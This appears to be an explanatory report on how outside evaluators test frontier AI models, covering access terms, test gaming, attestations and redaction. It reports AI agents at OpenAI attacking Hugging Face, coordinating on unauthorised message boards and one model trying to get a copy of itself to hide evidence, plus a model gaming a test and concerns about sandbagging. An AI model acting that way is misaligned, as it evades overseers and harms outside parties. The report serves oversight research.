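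AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way to get past the model's safeguards on any request, in six hours. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem stopped AISI from checking the final version. The Decoder reported that the problem was in the deployed version of the model.

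OpenAI answered that other outside testers had confirmed that the final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. Transformer objected in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public had only OpenAI's word for this and that the company was "grading its own homework". The configuration problem may well have been an honest mistake. But OpenAI had no obligation to wait for AISI to repeat its test, and it chose to release the model before AISI could do so.

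In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR broader access to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR received the final version of the model, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. OpenAI also provided a guide to running the model in its own coding software and updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report. It also told METR about incidents inside the company that METR could not have learned about from testing the finished model, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

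METR still did not get deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, and OpenAI kept its right to approve the published text. METR considered it very reasonable for developers to check reports for trade secrets.

### Six days at OpenAI

The fullest public record of what a developer has shown outsiders comes from the Hugging Face investigation in August 2026. Wijk and colleagues agreed its scope with OpenAI on 29 July and began work on the premises that evening. They were to answer seven questions:

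1. Which models took part in the attack, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the agents' main actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they work together, and if so, how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their misbehaviour?

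The first six questions closely match ones that METR had proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which is convenient for a developer because a "yes" shifts some of the blame from the model to the test. It was also worth asking, because many of the tasks turned out to be impossible to complete as intended, and the investigators concluded that this had pushed agents towards cheating.

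METR had also proposed three topics that the agreement left out: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, and OpenAI's own investigation and plans to fix the problems. An outsider would need much of this information to judge how far OpenAI was at fault and whether it could happen again. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, which suggested a broader pattern, but the investigators had no mandate to pursue it.

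OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. It said that on 26 June a model first gained administrator access to the software repository that the agents later used to communicate, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. The investigators' own analysis supported the end date, but checking the start date was outside their scope.

On the first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the agents' message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI provided about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries from the board. The complete board data arrived late on the last day, 31 July. In their first report to OpenAI, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data was.

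On 3 August the evaluators sent OpenAI a list of data that would settle the question. They also offered to go ahead without it, as long as they could describe the gaps in their report. OpenAI accepted, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble everything, and invited them back for 5 and 6 August. During that visit OpenAI explained that it had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in itself, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the vulnerabilities the agents had used. This is a sensible way to find the attackers, but it could easily miss agents that had helped in other ways.

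To measure how much was missing from the transcripts, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six. It then did the same with about 300 messages on the attack and traced 25% of them, which led to the estimate that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

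OpenAI shared this result on 12 August and invited the investigators back a second time. On 15 and 16 August it gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had found by searching the text of the test runs from 7 to 13 July for the message board's address. This method left much less room for judgement about which transcripts mattered. The new set overlapped with the earlier one, and together they came to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators traced another sample of messages and found that the agents in the new data had written well over 95% of the relevant ones. Some transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

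OpenAI was generous in other ways. Nine of its researchers spoke with the investigators in some depth, and it raised the limit on how much text the investigators could process from 40 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute to 400 million. But the investigators could not query the main model involved in the attack, an internal research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves. OpenAI attested that nobody had redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that anyone had.

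METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms, and it commented on four drafts. The investigators quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times in their private report to OpenAI. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations in the published version, where some of the others are paraphrased. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

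The investigators also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In June, METR had said that OpenAI's review had not led it to change the tone of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. The investigators admitted that they feared deterring future invitations, which may explain the difference. They wanted companies to keep sharing information about serious incidents, and METR depends on good relationships with those companies. They don't say which passages these concerns affected, so readers can't correct for them. Refusing payment doesn't reduce this pressure, because the investigators also needed OpenAI's permission to do such work again.

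### Does narrow access mean minimal compliance?

Developers have real security reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to words may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. With deeper access, a malicious evaluator might reconstruct some of the model. A model without safety training could help someone plan a cyberattack, and leaked notes on how to defeat a model's safeguards would be useful to criminals. Evaluators who work with several developers might also accidentally pass one company's methods to another. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, consulted 39 experts to map which types of access carry which risks.

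Evaluators can cause accidents too. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had incidents in which AI agents got out of control during tests. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* links to a report tracing such incidents to misconfigurations by Irregular, a testing firm that was one of the outside evaluators of GPT-5.5. A developer could reasonably ask for proof of an evaluator's security before handing over a model with its safeguards removed.

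Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks. A developer can keep the model on its own servers, give evaluators accounts that expire, log what they do, and show them the most sensitive documents on its premises. They conclude that grey-box access with substantial information is "clearly within reach". None of them lists a developer as an affiliation, and they worked from public documents, so they may underestimate how hard this is. But their list of precautions helps show which limits on access security can explain. Security is a good reason to withhold white-box access but a weak one for allowing only one week of testing, because an evaluator who sends prompts through the same interface for three more weeks learns little more about the model's design.

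Giving evaluators access also takes engineering work. Anthropic said that its early collaboration with METR required significant science and engineering support. A participant said that Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that ran its models at the time, which made it hard to keep a test version available, and that both organisations kept changing their contact people. Some of this work should get easier with practice. Charnock and colleagues suggest adopting standard terms, to avoid negotiating each evaluation from scratch, and having a dedicated staff member to support evaluators.

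The Hugging Face investigation suggests that evaluators can also make data easier for developers to provide. OpenAI, which was in the middle of its own investigation, first said that assembling the missing data would take too long. Twelve days after the investigators' first detailed request, it supplied a nearly complete set using a simple search much like one they had proposed. The set was narrower than their original request but good enough to answer their questions. A developer that wanted to hide the missing transcripts could have kept saying it lacked the time.

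Evaluators can't always make use of more access. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than the three investigators could read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. One of these agents missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Extra data would have been of limited use without more time, more staff or a more trustworthy assistant.

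A developer can therefore truthfully say that evaluators lack the capacity for deeper work. But evaluators have little reason to hire people for a month-long test if developers only give them a week. A developer could go first by promising 20 business days for its next few models, which would give evaluators a reason to prepare.

Short testing time looks more like minimal compliance than any other limit, because longer tests add few security risks and mainly threaten the launch date. But an ordinary rushed launch also leaves little time for testing. Evaluators can learn more by addressing the developer's stated objection and seeing how it responds. They can offer to work on its premises if it cites secrecy, or ask for something simpler if it cites staff time. If the developer still refuses, it probably had another reason.

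### When the US government limits access

In September 2026, Britain's AISI lost early access to some American models because of pressure from Washington. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first, though American testers did get access. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, and that Anthropic had not publicly explained why. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model.

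Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cited a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the same month. That would be consistent with the policy if American testers had already finished with Astra, but the reports don't show whether they had.

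The restriction did not apply to all outside evaluators. The American evaluator METR published an evaluation of Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic on the day the model came out, so the British institute's exclusion is not evidence that Anthropic was avoiding scrutiny. Safety testing may still have suffered considerably. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart.

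In October the White House restored the UK's access to new AI models after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan then confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But AISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, and a request from the White House had been enough to interrupt them. In The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan was confident that testing would continue but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

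## Can a developer prepare a system to pass, and can an evaluator tell?

A developer can make an evaluation's results misleading even when the evaluator has generous access. It can train a model on material that resembles the test, submit a version that differs from the one it releases, or run many tests and report only the results it likes.

Preparing for a test is often legitimate. A company that trains its model to refuse requests for help with weapons is doing what the test should encourage, and the result misleads only if the score improves more than the model's safety does. Submitting a version that differs from the released product is worse because evaluators may then learn little about the product, whatever the reason for the difference. Selective reporting can mislead even when every published number is correct. A model that games a test unasked, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, is a separate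 problem because the developer did not arrange the cheating and may be misled by the result too.

### How a drive through California exposed Volkswagen

The clearest case of a company building a product to recognise a test is Volkswagen's. In 2006 its engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, a harmful pollutant. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they found that they could not design a car that met the limits and that enough people would buy. They wrote software that recognised the official laboratory test, which followed a published driving pattern. The cars ran their emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the limit. About 590,000 of these cars, from model years 2009 to 2016, were sold in the United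 States, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

A small university team found the discrepancy. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on motorways, city streets and mountain roads in California. Two of the cars also took the standard test in the state's own laboratory, where one emitted about half the limit and the other less than half. On the road, one of these two emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that both were Volkswagens. The third car stayed at or below the limit on every route type except hilly rural roads, so a diesel could come much closer to its laboratory performance in ordinary driving.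 The project was cheap, with an award of about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

The road tests did not show why the results differed. Thompson and colleagues accused nobody and limited their conclusions to the three cars. Volkswagen exploited this uncertainty for more than 18 months, giving regulators data and presentations that pointed to innocent technical faults. The regulators asked increasingly specific questions and tested cars themselves. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015 and, as the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported, pleaded guilty in March 2017.

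The independent measurement revealed the discrepancy, but establishing the cause required regulators who could keep demanding answers. The EPA began screening for such software within a week of its first formal notice to Volkswagen. A later settlement required the company to test its cars with the same type of portable equipment that had been used to find the discrepancy.

An AI evaluation before release is more like the laboratory test than the drive through California, because the developer knows who is testing, when, and often roughly what they will ask.

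### Llama 4 and the best of many tries

In AI, the best-known dispute about a submitted version concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by the company LMArena. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns these votes into ratings that account for each opponent's strength.

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its high-profile entry on the LMArena leaderboard, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the model that people could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the standard version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

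Meta had at least put "Experimental" in the model's name, and LMArena described the problem as a difference over how to interpret its policy. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, was blunter in an interview with the Financial Times. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", and reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

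Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one entry. They analysed about two million votes covering 243 models from 42 providers, and collected a sample of battles between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models under private names. They found 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and another 10 from Google. A company could test many variants, release the one that scored best and leave the other scores unpublished.

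Publishing only the best-scoring variant raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a model's true rating is 1,200, and measured ratings vary around it by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of ten identical entries will then average about 1,215, and the best of 27 about 1,220. Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

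LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error and so showed no real difference. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection that a company can benefit from chance differences. LMArena's better argument was that the benefit is small and temporary. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new visitors vote on the released model. It also pointed out that the large gains in the study's simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. The simulation is also weak evidence because the study reports its result inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

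The two sides also disagreed about whether the private testing was fair. Singh and colleagues called it an undisclosed privilege for a few companies and found no academic laboratory that used it. LMArena said its policy had been public since March 2024 and the testing was open to everyone. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

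Fresh votes correct for luck, but they don't reveal the scores that a company chose not to publish. Willison complained that LMArena's first replies didn't address these unpublished scores. LMArena later planned that if a provider had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. Singh and colleagues wanted every score published permanently, including those of private variants. This would also let readers see how many attempts a good result took.

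In the same study, researchers trained models on mixtures containing different amounts of leaderboard data, then tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions similar to those on the leaderboard. The model trained without leaderboard data won 23.5% of its comparisons, and the one trained on a mixture with 70% leaderboard data won 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objected that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how far the same training would raise a rating based on human votes. The result does show that a score can more than double without a comparable gain in general ability.

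Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, so the Llama 4 case is not an example of a developer deceiving a safety evaluator. METR alleges no such deception in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol or in its 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report. Safety evaluators still need some protection against the same practices, especially because a developer may want a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, and even a capable model can score low if the attempt is weak.

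### Why more questions may not help

Research on fairness audits explains why an evaluator can't solve this problem just by asking more questions. These audits typically check whether an automated system, such as one that approves loans, treats two groups of people similarly.

Suppose a lender has 10,000 possible applicants, half in each of two groups. An auditor asks about 250 from each group and finds equal approval rates. The lender then changes its system but keeps those 500 answers the same, so an auditor who repeats the questions notices nothing. The other 9,500 answers could be anything. At the extreme, the lender could approve everyone else in one group and nobody else in the other, a difference of 95 percentage points in approval rates. A real lender would lose money this way, but it could discriminate far less blatantly and still evade the repeated test.

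In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) studied whether carefully chosen questions could stop a developer from manipulating a model to pass an audit. They proved that if a model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, no strategy for choosing questions protects the auditor better than picking them at random. Their experiments also found more flexible models harder to audit. They conclude that regulators need more than the ability to send questions. The proof covers systems that give yes-or-no answers, not chatbots, but modern language models are extremely flexible, so the same problem probably applies to them.

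A related problem arises when a company gives auditors a separate interface. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor who sees only that interface cannot detect manipulation if the answers satisfy the fairness rule. The auditor needs a source of information that the company doesn't control. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, for example, researchers found discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one.

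The independent source can be imperfect if the auditor knows roughly how often it is wrong. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues inferred people's gender from their names, and the inferences were right 94.2% of the time. In 127 comparisons, an honest company would therefore produce about 7 mismatches by accident, while a company that had altered a tenth of its answers would produce about 19. With 127 comparisons out of 750 queries, the method detected manipulation 70% of the time. But the estimate of accidental errors must also be independent of the company, which could otherwise overstate it to hide manipulated answers.

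### What each check can establish

Evaluators have several ways to get information that doesn't come from a single arranged test:

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the released product | How the model behaves for ordinary customers | Dangers before release, and models used only inside the company |
| Comparing the tested and released models | Whether their answers are statistically similar | Whether they differ on rare but dangerous requests |
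| Unannounced tests | How the system behaves when the developer doesn't know who is asking | The behaviour of unreleased models, which need the developer's cooperation |
| Internal records | What staff knew and decided, and when | Whatever nobody wrote down or the developer left out |
| Staff interviews | Whether employees' accounts agree with the company's | What the interviewees don't know or are afraid to say |
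| Attestations | What the developer has committed itself to | Whether the statement is true |

Comparing the tested and released models matters because AI systems change often. SecureBio tested versions of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the one OpenAI released. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a test of the released version can go out of date within days or weeks. They want every audit conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change.

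Most research on identifying models started from a consumer problem. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a customer who pays an online service for a particular model but may get a smaller or altered one. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem, in which the customer collects answers from a genuine copy of the model and from the service, then tests whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same source.

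These tests have become quite sensitive. *API-TAIL* (2026) needs only the text of the answers, and looks for answers that would be unusually surprising from the advertised model. It allows for harmless differences in settings, which tend to shift all the answers together. Across 26 honest services, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a service secretly used another model for 10% of its answers, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions.

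An evaluator would find this harder with a leading American model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) covers only open-weight models, whose genuine copies any customer can download for comparison. An evaluator of a private model could instead save the answers it got before release and compare them with the public product's answers. A mismatch could also come from a new safety filter or a change in the model's standing instructions, so the evaluator would still have to ask the developer for an explanation. A match would offer reassurance about ordinary requests but little about a handful of dangerous ones.

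*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) finds that a provider can sometimes get an unfair system to pass a typical fairness audit by changing a small number of answers. It proposes a procedure that prevents the provider from tailoring its changes to the auditor's questions. An AI evaluator can get some of the same protection by testing unannounced from ordinary customer accounts and changing its questions. This is much harder before release, because the developer controls access.

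Internal records and staff can explain a suspicious result, which outside testing rarely does. But neither is fully reliable. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for destroying documents, and OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for the Hugging Face investigators left out most of the relevant activity. An evaluator therefore learns most by comparing records, interviews and test results, and following up where they disagree.

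### METR's assurance checklist

METR tried a combination of these methods in 2025. During its evaluation of GPT-5, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", a set of assumptions that METR needed to make but could not confirm by testing the model. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

METR put a similar list to Anthropic that August, when it reviewed the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces the list. For each assumption, Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm it and briefly explain why. The assumptions included:

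- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant dangerous ability.
- The model had no unusual features affecting its abilities that Anthropic had kept from METR.
- Anthropic had not trained the model's written reasoning to look harmless.
- Anthropic had not seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in training, and had run monitoring that should have caught this.
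- METR had enough access to get results comparable to the best that Anthropic had seen internally.

These questions address ways a test result can be accurate but misleading. For example, if a developer had secretly trained a model to do badly at a dangerous task, an evaluator who saw only the answers might conclude that the model lacked the ability. Rerunning the same test would not let METR confirm that the model had it.

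METR then asked for more detail on five topics, including how Anthropic had checked its monitoring systems and whether any employee had raised a formal concern about the report. Anthropic changed one answer as a result. It had first said that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible, so it revised parts of its report.

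The correction mattered because Anthropic's argument relied partly on the model being unable to hide its reasoning on complex tasks. If training had discouraged the model from writing down bad intentions, their absence from its written reasoning would be weaker evidence that it had none. METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, partly because the model's abilities were limited, but it thought Anthropic was too confident about this part of the argument.

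METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR interviewed only one employee before publishing its review, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer models.

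The episode shows that an attestation can uncover an honest mistake, since answering a precise question and then defending the answer may make a company check what it thought it knew. It is much weaker evidence that METR would have caught a deliberate lie, because Anthropic found the error itself, and a company that wanted to mislead METR could have repeated its first answer.

### What would make a false attestation costly?

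Volkswagen paid heavily for its false statements as well as its pollution. It pleaded guilty to three crimes, including importing cars by means of false statements about their emissions. The criminal and civil penalties in the plea agreement came to $4.3 billion, and the Los Angeles Times put the total cost of the scandal at about $21 billion, or more than $35,000 per car.

Volkswagen cheated for years despite the prospect of a large penalty, because deterrence also depends on the chance of exposure. If a false statement earned a developer $500 million through an earlier release, a $4.3 billion penalty would outweigh that gain only if the chance of exposure were above about 12%.

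Precise wording raises that chance, because a later document or witness could disprove a statement that nobody trained the model to hide a particular ability. METR's list also asked Anthropic to confirm that it had "no known reasons" to think the model's test performance was especially misleading. That wording is fair to a company that can't know everything, but it gives a dishonest one an excuse, because an accuser would have to prove what the company knew. One remedy is to require the person who signs to ask the relevant teams first and keep a record of their replies.

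Lying is also riskier for a developer when more people can recognise the lie. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the completed checklist, so that someone who had worked on the training could spot a false answer. This helps only if employees can report one without losing their jobs.

A penalty should still allow corrections like Anthropic's. It could apply only to statements the developer knew were false or failed to correct after learning the truth.

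Anthropic's answers remain confidential, and METR could confirm only that the company had completed the list. If a leak or an accident later contradicted an answer, METR might notice, but the public would not have the answer to compare it with.

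## Who decides what an evaluator may publish?

Evaluators with deep access usually sign a non-disclosure agreement that gives the developer some control over the report, so they may learn a great deal that they can't publish. The developer's control ranges from commenting on a draft to vetoing the whole text, and readers need to know how much control it had in order to interpret the report.

### From a veto to a comment

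A developer has the most control when it must approve the whole text, as Anthropic did for two METR reviews. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that led to a catastrophe, and *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined whether the same model could cause one by automating research. Anthropic's control was mainly for removing sensitive information, but it could also veto publication altogether while the review process was still a pilot.

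Anthropic vetoed neither review, although the second was quite critical. Anthropic had based its conclusion that the risk was very low mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most reassuring answer they could choose was that the model had less than a 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five at first chose a different answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, but agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence. The episode therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic would have let METR publish the opposite conclusion.

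A favourable report is weaker evidence when the developer had a veto, since an unfavourable one might never have appeared. This is less of a problem if the public knows that a review is under way. Anthropic let METR say so throughout both reviews, so people could have noticed if a veto had stopped a report from appearing.

A narrower control, used in a contract that Reuters saw, bars the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The evaluator can write its own opinions but needs permission for each internal fact. Suppose it asks to publish twelve internal findings, six reassuring and six worrying, and the developer approves all the reassuring ones but only two of the worrying ones. Every published finding is true, but a quarter of them are worrying instead of half. Readers can trust that the evaluator stands behind each statement, but they can't assume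 that the published facts are typical.

The next arrangement is redaction in fixed categories, which lets the evaluator publish anything outside an agreed list. Anthropic accepted this in October 2026 for METR staff working inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture among the things Anthropic can remove. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників*.

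Readers of such a report know roughly what kind of information is missing. If the list of subjects that may be redacted is short, they can also infer that the developer did not remove a finding just because it was embarrassing. A category as broad as "intellectual property" is much less reassuring, because it could cover almost any fact about how a company trains its models. One remedy is to restrict the reasons for redaction as well as the subjects. OpenAI agreed in November not to ask Apollo Research to remove something simply because it was unfavourable, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

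The weakest control a developer can have is a right to comment on a draft. The developer suggests changes, and the evaluator decides whether to make them. Readers can hold the evaluator responsible for every sentence, but they can't see what it softened. The Hugging Face investigators changed their report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented, but didn't identify the passages they had changed.

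METR was more open about the changes to its sabotage review. Anthropic revised its own report after seeing METR's first draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR listed all eight in an appendix, so a reader can compare each with Anthropic's revised text and judge whether Anthropic had fixed the problem or METR had given way. Listing dropped objections would be useful under any of the four arrangements and would require very little work from the developer.

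### The Frontier Risk Report

METR tried a mixture of these controls in the spring of 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its research was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, concluding that agents at the time could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down.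 It expected rogue deployments to become a more serious danger within months.

The four companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. But each company could have its non-public information redacted or anonymized, and could leave the exercise without anyone announcing that it had taken part.

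METR noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It did not note the redaction of several interesting details that supported its main claims.

METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected the terms it offered, including the option to leave silently, as well as smaller decisions such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". That is a sensible rule, but it biases a report unless the writer applies it just as strictly to flattering claims.

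METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This probably made the companies more willing to share information, but if readers can't tell which company is which, one with unusually good monitoring gets little credit for it, and customers and legislators can't put pressure on the worst one. So although the companies had no veto and METR had the final say on the text, it still cared what they thought.

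### What silent exit does to the sample

A company could leave at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information. By then METR had prepared the private reports, so a company could learn what METR thought of it before deciding whether to stay. If it could have left only before testing began, its decision would have had little to do with the results.

Suppose eight companies join an exercise like this and four of them have weak monitoring. Two of those four leave after reading their private reports, so the public report covers six companies, two of them with weak monitoring. Readers conclude that a third of the industry has the problem, when the true figure is half.

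If the evaluator had published the eight names at the start, readers would notice that two companies were missing and could assume the worst about both, which in this example would be correct. Without the names, readers don't know that any company is missing. A company that left after a bad report looks the same as one that never joined, much as a developer hiding a bad test result in Dye's model looks the same as one that never ran the test. This is unfair to companies that had nothing to hide and weren't asked to join.

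Perhaps no company left METR's exercise. Readers can't tell, and the option to leave could have had an effect even if nobody used it. METR would have lost a quarter of its sample if one of its four companies had left, so it had a reason to avoid upsetting any of them. A company's threat to leave could work almost like a veto over the part of the report that concerned that company's own information.

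This problem affects the report's reassuring conclusion more than its alarming one. If agents at the remaining companies could start a small rogue deployment, the danger exists regardless of what was happening elsewhere. But the conclusion that agents could not make such a deployment very robust depends on security and monitoring, and a company that left might have had the weakest of both. That conclusion is therefore less reliable for the whole industry than for the four named companies.

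Silent exit has a reasonable defence. Nobody had run an exercise like this before, and cautious lawyers might have kept their companies out if joining had meant public embarrassment later. METR stressed that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Announcing the participants in advance would make that exercise much more informative, as would barring companies from leaving after they see the private report. METR's reviews for Anthropic are a precedent for announcing participants. Anthropic held a veto over those reviews, but the public knew they were happening, so they were harder to conceal than a company's part in the Frontier Risk Report.

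### Judging a redaction without reading it

The evaluator has often seen the redacted passages and can tell readers how much they matter. METR does this with a "redaction summary statement". For the Frontier Risk Report, it stated that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

A statement like this is useful as long as the reader has the same question as the evaluator. A detail about one company's monitoring might not change METR's view of the industry but still be very important to that company's customers. The statement also depends on a subjective judgement, as METR acknowledged.

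Readers learn more if the evaluator describes what it left out. After the 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato wrote that the organization had omitted details of its assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI. According to Sato, none of this affected METR's conclusions. Readers therefore know that the published extracts from the model's reasoning are incomplete, which a general assurance would not have revealed.

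METR's sabotage review in March 2026 went further and examined Anthropic's redactions one at a time. Anthropic had given METR the full text of its risk report, including five passages that it planned to hide from the public. METR used four criteria, which it had first applied to Anthropic's 2025 report:

1. Scope: what kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
2. Justification: does METR agree with the reason that Anthropic gave publicly?
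3. Balance: do the redactions weigh Anthropic's legitimate interests reasonably against the public's interest in transparency?
4. Materiality: do any of the redactions affect METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

Anthropic labelled four of the five removed passages as intellectual property and the fifth as a public safety matter. METR accepted the four intellectual property labels, although it said that one of those passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. It thought the fifth label should also have mentioned operational security. METR concluded that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside.

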